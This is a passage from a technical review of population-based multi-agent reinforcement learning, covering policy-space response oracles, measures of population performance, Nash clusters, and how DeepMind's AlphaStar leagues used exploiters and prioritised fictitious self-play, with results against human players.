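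On the other reading, the private reward is the objective that matters after training. Nobody then compares win rates or copies weights, so *J*_outer has no further effect. The agent that plays against people has a policy trained on the private reward, and its network still receives the latest private reward as an input at each step. Jaderberg and colleagues write that the rewards let agents "generate their own internal goals, such as capturing a flag".

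Neither the fetch test nor the defeats by the games testers settles whether the agents' goal was to capture flags or to win. With no opponents in the fetch test, one capture is enough to win, yet a pair of the best agents collected 37 flags. This fits a goal of capturing flags better than a goal of winning. But extra flags never hurt a team's chances in the full game, so training an agent to win would not have taught it when to stop. The agents kept to their routes while they lost to the testers, but their weights were frozen, and an agent whose only goal was to win could have lost in the same way.

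In the football study, Liu and colleagues examined the agents' value estimates, each member's running prediction of its future reward. In open play, the estimate came mostly from predicted rewards for chasing and moving the ball. Once one team had a clear advantage, it came mostly from the predicted reward or penalty for a goal. At those moments the private reward matched the result of the match, as it should if selection works. The two could still conflict in situations too rare to affect the win rate, which selection would not have corrected.

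The two readings predict different behaviour only where the private reward conflicts with winning. For example, a team might be one flag ahead with ten seconds left, and a member might have to choose between tagging an opponent far from the base and defending the flag from another opponent nearby. If members with equal win rates but different reward tables chose differently there, and their choices matched their tables, the second reading would gain real support. None of the three studies ran such a test. The choices might also follow neither objective, because a policy is a set of learned responses and may repeat what worked in similar-looking positions.

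The apple games are harder to fit into the first reading because they have no single outer objective for the private reward to serve. Within the same training run, selection favoured policies that collected more apples for their own player and reward networks that led the group to collect more. A player that cleans the water therefore hurts its policy's chances of selection while improving those of its reward network.

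## Game-playing populations, 2017 to January 2019: the mixture as the solution

When strategies beat one another in a circle, as the three outside football teams did, a game may have no single best strategy. In the game Colonel Blotto, for example, two players each divide 10 coins among three areas. The player with more coins in an area wins it, and whoever wins more areas wins the game. A split of 5, 5 and 0 beats 4, 3 and 3, which beats 6, 2 and 2, which beats 5, 5 and 0. A player who knows the opponent's split can always win two areas to one by copying it and then moving one coin from the largest pile to each of the other two.

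A player can therefore be safe only by choosing at random among several splits. PBT returns the member with the highest score, but in Blotto that member would lose every game to an opponent who had prepared for it. Between 2017 and early 2019, researchers at DeepMind developed methods that return a whole population, with a probability for each member.

### Policy-space response oracles

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a general method of this kind, *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO). An oracle here is any training procedure that takes a set of opponents and returns a policy that does well against them. PSRO starts with one policy, which plays at random, and repeats four steps:

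1. *Payoff table.* The program plays the policies against one another and records the average results.
2. *Mixture.* From the table it computes a probability for each policy. In a two-player zero-sum game, this can be the Nash mixture.
3. *Best response.* It trains a new policy against opponents drawn from the mixture. These opponents are frozen, so any reinforcement learning method will do.
4. *Growth.* It adds the new policy to the population and returns to step 1.

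Suppose the first policy always plays rock. The mixture is then all rock, and the best response is paper. With rock and paper in the table, the mixture is all paper, and the best response is scissors. Simple self-play takes the same two steps, but its next policy is rock again. PSRO keeps all three strategies in its table, so the new mixture plays each with probability one third. No policy can earn more than zero against that mixture, so the search ends. The program computes the mixture from the table without training any member on it.

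PSRO with exact best responses and a Nash mixture is the older double oracle algorithm, which always reaches an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games but may have to find every strategy first. Using equal probabilities in step 2 instead gives fictitious play, and putting all the weight on the newest policy gives iterated best response. Lanctot and colleagues preferred mixtures that give every policy some probability, because a policy trained only against an equilibrium never learns to handle situations that the equilibrium avoids.

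Lanctot's team also tested whether players need the mixture after training. In their laser-tag game, two agents moved around a small map, and each earned a point for tagging the other. The team first trained pairs of agents without a population, then paired agents from separate runs that differed only in their random seeds. On the smallest map, the average combined score fell from 30.44 to 20.03, a loss of 34%, because the agents had adapted to the habits of one opponent. The team then trained ten levels of policies with a faster, approximate version of PSRO and repeated the swap.

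| Map | Loss without a population | Loss with the mixture | Loss with the top-level policy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| small2 | 34.2% | 5.5% | 14.7% |
| small3 | 62.5% | 8.2% | 27.0% |
| small4 | 71.7% | 15.0% | 11.8% |

Lanctot and colleagues take this as evidence that the mixture matters during play. The results on the first two maps support this, but on the third the top-level policy alone lost less than the mixture. On all three maps, most of the benefit came from training against a population, and a single member playing alone kept much of that benefit.

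*Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) and *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) extend the method. In the second, language models generate the policies.

### What it means for a population to improve

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, ask what a training program should maximise when there is no best agent. They write φ(*v*, *w*) for the result of agent *v* against agent *w*, which is positive if *v* wins. In a *transitive* game, every agent has a rating *f*, and the difference in ratings decides the result:

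φ(*v*, *w*) = *f*(*v*) − *f*(*w*)

Raising an agent's rating then helps it against everyone. In a *cyclic* game, by contrast, each agent's results average to zero over all possible opponents:

∫ φ(*v*, *w*) d*w* = 0 for every *v*

Because any gain against some opponents comes with an equal loss against others, "improve the agent" is not a well-defined goal until someone specifies which opponents count.

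Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric two-player zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. For example, suppose agents A, B and C have ratings of 1, 0 and −1, and the cyclic part adds 3 to A's margin over B, B's over C and C's over A. A then beats B and B beats C, each by 4, but C beats A by 1 despite having the lowest rating.

Their solution is to measure populations instead of agents. The *relative population performance* of population *P* against population *Q* is

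*v*(*P*, *Q*) = Σ *p*ᵢ · *q*ⱼ · φ(*i*, *j*)

where *p* and *q* are the equilibrium mixtures when one side may use only members of *P* and the other only members of *Q*. In a transitive game, this number is just the rating of the best member of *P* minus the rating of the best member of *Q*. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, it works out as follows.

| Population | Against rock alone | Against all three |
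|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 |
| Rock, rock | 0 | −1 |
| Rock, paper | +1 | −1/3 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | +1 | 0 |
| Rock, rock, paper, scissors | +1 | 0 |

The population of rock, paper and scissors scores +1 against rock alone because it can always play paper. Adding a second copy of rock does not improve a population's score, whether or not the population includes the other strategies. Each strategy alone scores −1 against the full population, so an opponent can fully exploit any single member but cannot exploit the population as a whole.

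A member's own score can be a poor guide to its value for the population. In the last population in the table, scissors has the worst average result, −1/4, because it meets two rocks, and paper has the best, +1/4. In an exploit step of PBT, scissors would therefore copy paper, and the population's value against all three strategies would fall from 0 to −1/3. Difference payoffs, which Wolpert and Tumer proposed for groups of learners, would protect scissors, because removing it lowers the population's value by 1/3, while removing one of the rocks does not change that value.

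Relative population performance assumes that both sides play their best mixtures, so it ignores how much a population could win from a weak opponent. One population might have three agents that beat one another in a cycle but win only 55% of the time, while another has three that form the same cycle and win every time. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example in which two such populations tie, although the second would win far more against an opponent who always played rock.

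They therefore add a second measure, *effective diversity*:

*d*(*P*) = Σ *p*ᵢ · *p*ⱼ · max(φ(*i*, *j*), 0)

Here *p* is the Nash mixture within the population. The measure adds up how heavily the members of the mixture beat one another. It is 1/3 for the three decisive agents and 1/30 for the three that win only narrowly. Extra copies and members with zero weight in the mixture don't raise it.

Lanctot and colleagues had already seen in a small poker game that a method can be better at exploiting opponents but less safe. PSRO won more against fixed, weaker opponents than a method based on fictitious play did, but late in training PSRO's strategy was easier to exploit.

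### Training members on their strengths

Once a population contains the equilibrium, PSRO with a Nash mixture has nothing left to train for, because no new policy can beat the mixture. Balduzzi and colleagues designed the *rectified Nash response* to keep the population growing. The program takes each member that the Nash mixture uses and trains a copy of it only against members it already beats or ties, weighted by their shares of the mixture. The member's training signal is

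Σ *p*ⱼ · max(φ(new version, *j*), 0)

Rock therefore trains mainly against scissors, paper against rock, and scissors against paper. If each worked on its weakness instead, by training against the strategy that beats it, rock would become more like scissors, paper more like rock, and scissors more like paper. The three would move closer together, and the population would cover fewer strategies.

The members' training signals, weighted by their shares of the mixture, add up to the population's effective diversity. But a member can raise its own signal while lowering the total. Suppose rock, paper and scissors each beat one opponent by 0.5 and lose to the other by 0.5. Rock then changes to beat scissors by 0.6 and lose to paper by only 0.1. It has improved against both opponents, and its training signal has gone up. But effective diversity also includes paper's wins over rock, which are now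 smaller. Once the program recomputes the Nash mixture, effective diversity falls from 0.17 to 0.06. Balduzzi's method limits this loss by keeping the old rock in the population alongside the new one.

The team compared the rectified method with self-play and two versions of PSRO, one with a Nash mixture and one with equal probabilities. The games were Blotto, with 10 coins and three areas, and *differentiable Lotto*, in which players place servers on a plane to attract nine customers. Each method had the same budget of calls to the training oracle, and the team scored the results by relative population performance. The rectified method did best in both games over a wide range of budgets. The two versions of PSRO performed about equally, and self-play came last. In Lotto, only the rectified method expanded its range of strategies at every iteration.

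Self-play did worse partly because it normally returns only its last agent, while the other methods return whole populations. When Balduzzi and colleagues kept every agent self-play produced, it slightly outperformed both versions of PSRO in Blotto but still came last in Lotto, by a smaller margin. The rectified method stayed ahead in both games, but these are small games built almost entirely from cycles. They also warn that the rectified method can fill a population with specialists whose tricks each work against only one opponent.

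### The first AlphaStar

StarCraft II is a far larger game. Two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, and each has to send scouts to see what the other is doing. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (January 2019) compares the game to rock-paper-scissors because it has no single best strategy. The first version of AlphaStar played only one of the game's three races, the Protoss, against other Protoss players on a single map.

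DeepMind first trained a network to imitate human StarCraft games. The network beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent 95% of the time, and DeepMind used it to start a league. New agents branched off from existing ones, while frozen versions of the originals remained as opponents. The league ran for 14 days, and each agent played up to 200 years' worth of StarCraft.

DeepMind gave each agent its own learning objective to keep the league diverse, and these objectives could change during training. One agent might train to beat a single rival, while another might train to beat a range of opponents and build more of one type of unit. An agent with a single rival could fully meet its objective and still lose to most of the league.

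The designers chose what to deliver according to their target for the whole league. DeepMind describes the "final AlphaStar agent" as the components of the league's Nash distribution, "the most effective mixture of strategies that have been discovered". An agent with an unusual objective was included only if it had some weight in that mixture. The newest agents had the most weight, which DeepMind interprets as a sign of continual progress against all earlier competitors.

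AlphaStar first played Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a leading professional whose main race was Zerg, and won 5–0. After another week of training, it also won 5–0 against Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, one of the ten strongest Protoss players in the world. These results are impressive, but the samples are small, and a player who wins 55% of games would win five in a row about once in 20 attempts. AlphaStar also received information about all visible units directly, while the human players had to move a camera around the map. MaNa later won an exhibition game against a prototype that had to use the camera and had trained for only seven days.

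### Five games, five agents

Irpan points out in *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2* that MaNa faced a different agent in every game of the match, and describes the five agents as the least exploitable in the league. According to DeepMind, the final agent was drawn from the Nash distribution without replacement. Under either description, AlphaStar was not playing the Nash mixture.

To play a mixture, the program must make a new draw before every game, and it may draw the same member several times. Drawing without replacement changes how often each member plays. Suppose one agent has a probability of 80% and four others have 5% each. Over five games, the first agent should play four on average, but if the program draws without replacement, every agent plays exactly once.

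It can also make the next strategy predictable. If a player draws rock, paper and scissors without replacement over three games, an opponent who has seen rock in the first game can play scissors in the second and either win or tie, gaining half a point on average. Only one strategy is left for the third game, so the opponent is certain to win it. Over the three games, the opponent gains an average of 1.5 points, compared with zero against the real mixture.

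MaNa could hardly have used this, because he didn't know which agents were in the league. The change of agents probably made his task harder, since he could not learn one opponent's habits over several games the way the two testers did in Capture the Flag. Irpan reports that, for this reason, some of his friends wanted to see a professional play a long series against one AlphaStar agent. The 5–0 matches did not test whether a professional with time to study could beat either a single agent or the mixture.

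Even the correct mixture covers only strategies the search has already found, as did the hall of fame in early coevolution. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that an agent that looks inferior may belong to a cycle nobody has fully observed. A professional player can use a strategy from outside the league.

### How many members a game needs

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) offer an explanation of how large a population must be to escape such cycles. They picture a game as an upright spinning top. Height stands for skill, and the width at each height shows how many strategies of similar skill beat one another in cycles. The bottom is narrow because very few strategies lose to everything. The middle is wide, and the top narrows again because few strategies still work against strong opponents.

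The number of strategies at a mediocre level can be enormous. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that, for any chosen pattern of wins and losses among 47 strategies, tic-tac-toe contains 47 strategies that produce it, and that Go has a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. In their proof, the players use their early moves to signal which strategy they are following, then win or lose on purpose as the pattern requires. People would not normally play like this, but the proof shows that no population could cover all the ways of playing at a mediocre level.

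Czarnecki's team then study a simplified game with layers of skill. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, and cycles occur only within a layer. At each training step, a new strategy that beats all current members replaces one of them. Once the population has passed the widest layer, it is certain to reach the top if it has at least as many members as there are strategies in the highest layer it has reached. Below the widest layer, it needs at least as many members as that layer has strategies for the same guarantee.

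A new strategy has to beat the strongest current member, so it can't come from a lower layer. It may come from the same layer, but once the population is large enough, no strategy in that layer beats all its members, and the next one has to come from a higher layer. Self-play, with a population of one, has no such guarantee and can keep cycling within one layer.

Above the widest layer, each layer is no larger than the one below it, so the required population shrinks as the members improve. A program that starts by imitating people, as AlphaStar did, begins higher up and may avoid the widest layer.

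Most real games do not have such neat layers, so Czarnecki and colleagues group strategies into *Nash clusters*. The strategies in the Nash mixture of the whole game form the first cluster. The researchers remove these, compute the Nash mixture of the rest to get the second cluster, and repeat until no strategies are left. Measured by relative population performance, no cluster loses to a later one. If a population contains a complete cluster, any new strategy that beats every member must belong to a stronger cluster.

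They tested the idea on samples of roughly 1,000 strategies per game, including small versions of Go, tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. Training started with the weakest strategies and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest available strategy that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, but above a critical size, which varied between games, almost all runs reached the strongest strategies. A purely transitive game needed only one member, while no population size was enough for a purely cyclic game.

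Designers can't use the theory to work out how many members to train, because they would have to search the whole game to find the size of the widest layer. The evidence for StarCraft is also weaker than for the board games. It comes from 900 agents in the later AlphaStar league, where each new agent had trained against earlier ones, so the spinning-top shape partly reflects how DeepMind trained them. Blotto doesn't have this shape, because its Nash clusters keep growing as skill increases. The rectified Nash experiments therefore used a game where a population remains necessary even at the highest skill levels.

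Where the top narrows to a single strategy, the designers can deliver one member of the population, and the others matter only because they helped to train it. But even for Go on a 3 × 3 board, the strongest cluster in the sample contained more than one strategy.

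## The AlphaStar league of October 2019: members trained to help another member win

DeepMind dropped the mixture in its second version of AlphaStar. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin et al., 2019) describes a league of twelve learning agents. DeepMind meant to deliver only three of them, the *main agents*, one for each StarCraft race, which trained to beat every opponent. The other nine were *exploiters*, which trained against the main agents or the whole league so that their wins would expose weaknesses. After training, only the main agents played people on Battle.net, the game's official online server.

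In January 2019, the league's Nash mixture determined which agents DeepMind delivered, so any agent could be selected. In the October league, the designers decided before training that only main agents would be selected, so an exploiter would not have gone to Battle.net even if it beat every other member. It could affect the result only by changing what a main agent learned.

### Twelve learners and almost 900 frozen players

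All twelve agents started from networks that imitated human players. DeepMind trained one network per race on 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22% of the rankings, then refined it on 16,000 winning games by much stronger players. On average, these networks already ranked above 84% of human players. Reinforcement learning then ran for 44 days, using 32 of Google's TPU chips for each agent.

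During training, the program regularly saved frozen copies of the agents and added them to the league as opponents. By the end, the league had almost 900 of these copies. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) reports an 888 by 888 payoff table for the league.

The roles differed in which opponents an agent played, when the program saved a copy of the agent, and whether it then reset the agent to the imitation network.

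| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Opponents | 35% current main agents, 50% all frozen players, 15% frozen players that still cause trouble | main agents, current or frozen | all frozen players |
| Program saves a copy | every 2 billion steps | after the agent beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | after the agent beats every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
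| Reset | never | after every copy | after a copy, with 25% probability |

Each agent learned from about 50,000 steps per second, so two billion steps took about 11 hours. At that rate, a main agent produced about 95 frozen copies in 44 days. A main exploiter had less than a day to find a weakness before it went back to its starting weights. League exploiters went about two days between resets on average, or less if they reached the 70% mark early. Resets keep the exploiters varied, because an agent that starts again from human-like play may find a different trick than last time.

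Main agents play 15% of their games against past main exploiters and "forgotten" main agents, older versions that the current agent can no longer beat. DI-engine's *Source code for ding.league.starcraft_player*, an open-source version of the league, shows one way to find these opponents. The program first looks for past main exploiters that still beat the main agent in more than 70% of games. If there are none, it looks for past versions of a main agent that the current one beats in fewer than 70% of games. If it finds neither, the agent plays a current main agent.

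A freshly reset main exploiter may face an opponent that has trained for weeks, and an exploiter that loses nearly every game learns almost nothing from the results. A main exploiter that wins less than 20% of its games against a current main agent therefore also plays older, weaker versions of the main agents.

### How the league picks opponents

Uniform fictitious self-play gives every past player the same chance of being the next opponent. Late in training, this wastes many games on players that the learner beats almost every time. The league instead uses *prioritised fictitious self-play* (PFSP). If *x* is the probability that learner *A* beats a frozen player, the program picks player *B* with probability

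P(*B*) = *f*(*x* against *B*) / Σ *f*(*x* against *C*)

where the sum runs over all candidates *C*. The weighting function *f* determines which opponents the learner meets most often. By default it is (1 − *x*)^*p*, which favours opponents that beat the learner, and a larger *p* favours them more. DI-engine uses *p* = 2 for main agents and league exploiters. The other choice is *x*(1 − *x*), which favours opponents of about the learner's own strength. The league uses it for main exploiters that need easier opponents and for main agents that are struggling.

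Suppose the learner beats three candidates 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. With (1 − *x*)², their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.81. Dividing each weight by the total of 1.07 gives the probabilities in the third column.

| Learner's win rate | Equal chances | (1 − *x*)² | *x*(1 − *x*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 1% | 21% |
| 50% | 33% | 23% | 58% |
| 10% | 33% | 76% | 21% |

The difference grows with the size of the league. Suppose a learner beats 99 of 100 frozen players in 90% of games, but beats the last one, an exploiter, in only 10%. If all opponents are equally likely, the learner meets the exploiter in 1% of its games, so losing to it has little effect on training. With (1 − *x*)², the exploiter has a weight of 0.81 and the other 99 have a combined weight of 0.99, so the learner plays the exploiter in 45% of its games.

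PFSP also changes what the learner maximises. Write *x*ᵢ for its win rate against player *i*. With equal chances, training raises the average of the *x*ᵢ. With PFSP, an improvement against player *i* counts in proportion to (1 − *x*ᵢ)², so a small training step goes in the same direction as a step that lowers

Σ (1 − *x*ᵢ)³

because the derivative of (1 − *x*)³ is −3(1 − *x*)². Cubing makes one bad result count for more than several slightly imperfect ones. For example, an agent that wins 95%, 95% and 20% of its games against three opponents has an average of 70%, and an agent that wins 65% against each has an average of 65%. The first is better on average, but its sum is 0.51 and the second's is only 0.13. As *p* grows, the worst result dominates the sum more and more, until only the lowest win rate matters. Vinyals and colleagues therefore describe this weighting as a smooth approximation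 of max-min optimisation, which raises the minimum instead of the average.

Rock-paper-scissors shows why this matters when a single member has to replace a mixture of members. If a draw counts as half a win and the learner plays equally often against frozen rock, paper and scissors, any policy averages 50%, whether it always plays rock or chooses at random. The average therefore gives no reason to mix, but the lowest win rate does, because it is 0% for a policy that always plays rock and 50% for one that plays each move a third of the time. The second policy is the Nash mixture again, inside one network instead of spread over three members. AlphaStar's networks also sample their actions from a probability distribution, and DeepMind credits the use of human data with letting one network per race hold many strategies.

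Under PFSP, an opponent that the learner always beats has a weight of zero and disappears from training, so the learner could forget how to beat it. The league therefore runs extra games to keep its win-rate estimates current, and an old opponent returns once the learner starts losing to it. But like the hall of fame in early coevolution, PFSP covers only strategies that some member has already found.

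### What each member is paid for

Every agent in the league received +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Unlike in Capture the Flag, rewards were not discounted, so an eventual win counted in full even at the first step of the game. All the agents also received a penalty for moving away from the imitation network. The main agents could earn bonuses for following the build order and the set of units from a randomly drawn human game, with each type of bonus active a quarter of the time. None of these terms depends on how well another member does later.

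In its announcement of the new version, DeepMind compares exploiters to a player's friends, who help with practice by playing particular strategies. It writes that exploiters "focus on helping the main agent grow stronger". The designers added exploiters for that purpose, but exploiters aren't rewarded for it. Each game is zero-sum, and an exploiter earns +1 for beating a main agent whether or not the main agent learns from the defeat.

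Suppose a main exploiter discovers an early attack that beats the main agent in 70% of games. The program adds a frozen copy of the exploiter to the league. The main agent wins only 30% of its games against this copy, so the copy's weight in PFSP is 0.49, compared with 0.01 for a player that the main agent beats 90% of the time. The main agent now meets the attack often and, because it is also rewarded for winning, learns to stop it. Once it wins 90% of these games, the copy's weight falls to 0.01 as well. *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023), which applies league training to simulated football, also describes the exploiter as helping the main agent fix a weakness by adding a copy of itself to the population.

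The league therefore relies on the choice of opponents, rather than a shared reward, to make the exploiter help the main agents. The exploiter must play the main agents, and they must also play frozen copies of it. Without those return games, the exploiter could earn the same reward with the same attack without helping any other member.

A programmer who rebuilt the AlphaStar league for a different game wrote about it in *Setting `policies_to_train` on a per-episode granularity*, a post on the forum of the software library Ray. According to the post, a match in AlphaStar updates only the agent for which the program arranged it, so the current main agent may learn nothing from a game against an exploiter. In the programmer's first version, both sides learned from every match, and training collapsed. Weak exploiters supplied too much of the main agent's experience, so it picked up habits that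 beat them but left it open to stronger opponents. The results improved once only one side learned from each match. This is a single rebuild in another environment, but it illustrates how easily an exploiter can harm the agent it is supposed to help.

An exploiter's reward can also be a poor measure of its value to the league, which Wolpert and Tumer's difference payoff would estimate. Suppose one main exploiter wins 80% of its games with an attack that an earlier exploiter already used. Its average reward is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, but the league would lose little without it. Another wins only 40% of its games, but with a completely new strategy. Its average reward is −0.2, though the main agents may learn more from playing it. The time limit on saving copies helps here, because the program adds the second exploiter to the league after four billion steps even if its win rate never gets near 70%.

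The comparison to a helpful friend fits league exploiters less well than main exploiters. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) divides the league into agents that try to beat everyone and agents that try to beat the main agent. But league exploiters also play everyone, since their opponents are the same frozen players that the main agents meet in half their games, weighted by the same PFSP rule. They are exploiters because they never play the current agents, a reset can erase what they have learned, and no member trains specifically against them. A league exploiter can therefore specialize in a strategy that beats the whole league but would lose to a simple counter that no member has tried.

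The league also has no exploit step like the one in PBT. The nearest thing to a selection criterion is the PFSP weight, which gives a frozen player more games the more often it beats the learner. The weight depends on the learner, so the same frozen player may get many games against the Zerg main agent and few against the Protoss one. DeepMind wanted a set of main agents that nobody could easily exploit, but it built that target into the matchmaking and the output rule rather than giving it to any member as a reward.

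### Do the exploiters improve the main agents?

Vinyals and colleagues tested this by training three leagues with different members. They rated the main agents by Elo against a fixed set of opponents. They also measured each league's relative population performance, reported here as a win rate, so 50% means an even match.

| League | Elo of the main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
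| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Each kind of exploiter improved both results, and the main agents gained 284 Elo points in total. By the paper's Elo formula, that lead would mean winning about 67% of games against main agents trained without exploiters. An approximation printed beside the formula gives 76%.

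The Elo column rates only the main agents, so its rise shows that the exploiters made them better. The relative population performance column covers the whole league, so it can rise because the main agents improved or because the exploiters added strategies of their own. Since DeepMind delivered only main agents, the 284-point Elo gain is the more relevant result, even though the jump from 6% to 62% in relative population performance looks more impressive.

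The choice of test opponents may have favoured the full league. The opponents included 17 agents trained to follow particular strategies, such as building cannons close to the enemy base, but also the first 20 main agents and the first 20 league exploiters from a full league run. A main agent trained alongside league exploiters has already practised against opponents of that kind.

The experiments were also much smaller than the real league. They used one map and only Protoss-versus-Protoss games, and stopped after ten billion steps. At AlphaStar's usual speed, that is a little over two days, enough to produce five frozen copies of a main agent. Each rating is precise because it is based on 11,000 games, but repeating the training could have given different results.

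Every agent in the real league had the same hardware, so the exploiters, which DeepMind never planned to deliver, used three-quarters of the computing power. Zhang and colleagues note that the three roles add significantly to the resources needed for training. A fairer comparison would have given a league of main agents the same total computing power, for example by training more of them, but none of the three leagues in the ablation was set up this way.

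### Self-play, old opponents and human habits

The league without exploiters split its games evenly between self-play and PFSP. Vinyals and colleagues compared this combination with each method alone, in the same small setup. They measured forgetting by taking an agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions and averaging it over training.

| Opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
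|---|---|---|
| All past players, equal chances | 1,143 | 69% |
| All past players, PFSP | 1,273 | 70% |
| Self-play only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Self-play and PFSP | 1,540 | 71% |

Agents trained by self-play improved quickly but forgot how to beat some of their earlier versions. At a typical point in training, the agent beat at least one old version less than half the time. Agents that played only past players forgot much less, but their Elo ratings were hundreds of points lower. Among these agents, choosing hard opponents more often, a method called prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP), added 130 points compared with choosing all past players equally often, and made almost no difference to forgetting. Agents trained with both self-play and PFSP were about as strong as those trained with self-play alone and forgot about as little as those trained with PFSP alone.

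Adding PFSP to self-play gained only 21 Elo points, which means winning 51% or 52% of games, but the benefit was much larger on the forgetting measure. An opponent who can search for old weaknesses will notice what the agent has forgotten, though someone who plays it once with an ordinary strategy rarely will.

Human data had an even larger effect. Without any, the agent reached an Elo of 149. The imitation network reached 936 without reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning from this starting point, with no further human data, raised the rating only to 1,020. Adding the penalty for moving away from the imitation network raised it to 1,400, and the bonuses for following human strategies brought it to 1,540.

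Together, the penalty and the bonuses therefore added 520 points, almost twice as many as the exploiters did, although neither rewards winning. They probably help by keeping the agent exploring. Building air units and using them badly loses games, so an agent that has learned to fight on the ground will stop building them long before it can use them well. A reward for following a human strategy keeps it practising with them. The main agents, like the members with private rewards in Capture the Flag, won more games when trained on something other than the result.

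### What happened in the league over 44 days

In the full run, the main agents of all three races improved steadily. They also improved against the 17 fixed strategies, which were not part of the league. The main exploiters got worse by their own reward, which Vinyals and colleagues take as a sign that the main agents were becoming harder to exploit.

That reading is plausible, but the reset rule could produce the same decline. A main exploiter always starts from the imitation network and trains for at most four billion steps, while the main agents keep everything they have learned. Late in training, an exploiter has less than a day to catch up with opponents that have trained for weeks. Its win rate could fall even if the main agents still had weaknesses, because it would lose most games before reaching a position where it could exploit one.

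AlphaStar's exploiters probably did miss some weaknesses. Huang, Wu and colleagues report in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* that exploiters trained towards specific goals are much better at finding weaknesses. The results against the 17 fixed strategies are stronger evidence that the main agents became more robust, since those opponents did not start over every day. But DeepMind chose the 17 strategies by hand, so they cover only weaknesses that somebody had thought to test.

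The roles also produced very different patterns of wins. Vinyals and colleagues counted cycles of three players in which each beat the next in at least 70% of games. They found about 3,000,000 cycles with at least one exploiter and about 200 with only main agents. The number of players in each role explains only a small part of this difference. Judging by the schedule for saving copies, about a third of the frozen players were main agents, so about one in 27 groups of three would consist of main agents alone, but only about one in 15,000 cycles did. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones and the exploiters, while the exploiters mostly beat one another in circles.

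At each stage, the league's Nash mixture put most of its weight on recent players and little on earlier ones. For example, one main agent saved on day 20 entered the mixture that day but had lost all its weight to newer players five days later. DeepMind therefore lost little performance against the league's opponents by delivering the latest main agent instead of a mixture.

### The main agents against people

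The delivered agents played under tighter limits than the January version. They saw the map through a camera, as people do, and could take at most 22 actions in five seconds. TLO, who had advised the team on these limits, found the new conditions very fair.

Battle.net gives each player a rating similar to Elo. The table compares the three imitation networks with the main agents after 44 days.

| | Protoss | Terran | Zerg |
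|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation network, rating | 3,607 | 3,947 | 3,544 |
| Main agent, rating | 6,275 | 6,048 | 5,835 |
| Main agent, games won | 25 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 18 of 30 |

These ratings put the main agents in the Grandmaster league with all three races and above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server. The agents made most of their progress in the first 27 days, which took them into the top 0.5%. The remaining 17 days took them to the top 0.15% on average.

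Battle.net matches players with opponents of similar strength, so win counts alone are a poor measure of an agent's strength. The ratings adjust for opponents' strength. Vinyals and colleagues checked their rating method on 200 of TLO's own games and got 6,334, almost exactly his official 6,336. The Protoss agent was rated slightly below him. The Zerg agent was clearly weaker. By Battle.net's model, a player with the Protoss agent's rating would beat one with the Zerg agent's rating about 78% of the time. Results against particular races are less certain, since some come from as few as four games.

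Smithsonian Magazine quotes Dave Churchill, one of the paper's reviewers, who thought some people could still beat AlphaStar. He compared the players it had beaten to "benchwarmers in the NBA". He also pointed out that AlphaStar has to train on any new map, whereas people adapt much faster. A few weeks before the test, the game's publisher had changed the set of maps. DeepMind did not retrain the agents and used only the four of the seven maps that the publisher had kept.

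AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts, and DeepMind stopped an earlier round of tests when AlphaStar's identity became known after 50 games. Anonymity kept the conditions stable but also prevented opponents from preparing for a particular agent. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not directly measure AlphaStar's "susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play".

The main exploiters' whole task was to play the same main agents repeatedly, for up to four billion steps at a time. The improvement in Elo suggests that the exploiters' frozen copies made the main agents stronger. The league could not test whether a person with time to study the agents, like the two testers in Capture the Flag, would find a weakness the exploiters had missed. MaNa told DeepMind that he could "still spot some of the system's weaknesses" in the new version.

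That question matters more under the new output rule. In October, one network played every game for its race, whereas previously a different agent had played each game, so any protection against a well-prepared opponent had to come from variety in that network's play. Thirty anonymous games per race cannot show how much its play varied.

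## Later leagues and partner populations, 2020 to 2026: members that earn their reward and fail the population

In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) counted the units that AlphaStar's Zerg agent built in published replays. It relied on the same four unit types in every game against other Zerg players, and built a few others only against Terran and Protoss. Huang and colleagues report that grandmasters in these replays easily beat AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush, in which a player builds cannons beside the opponent's base. DeepMind had a cannon-building agent among its 17 fixed test opponents, so league training failed to remove a weakness that its designers already knew to look for.

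Both groups worked at the Chinese company Tencent, and both tried to improve the league by changing its exploiters.

### Exploiters too weak to exploit

Han's team began by rebuilding AlphaStar's league on much less hardware. Their system played only Zerg on a single map, and it generated game experience about 73 times more slowly than DeepMind's. The league had one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters, with the same roles as in AlphaStar. The main agent kept getting stronger, but in several repeat runs it settled within a few days on one of two early attacks. The whole league used only a few types of units.

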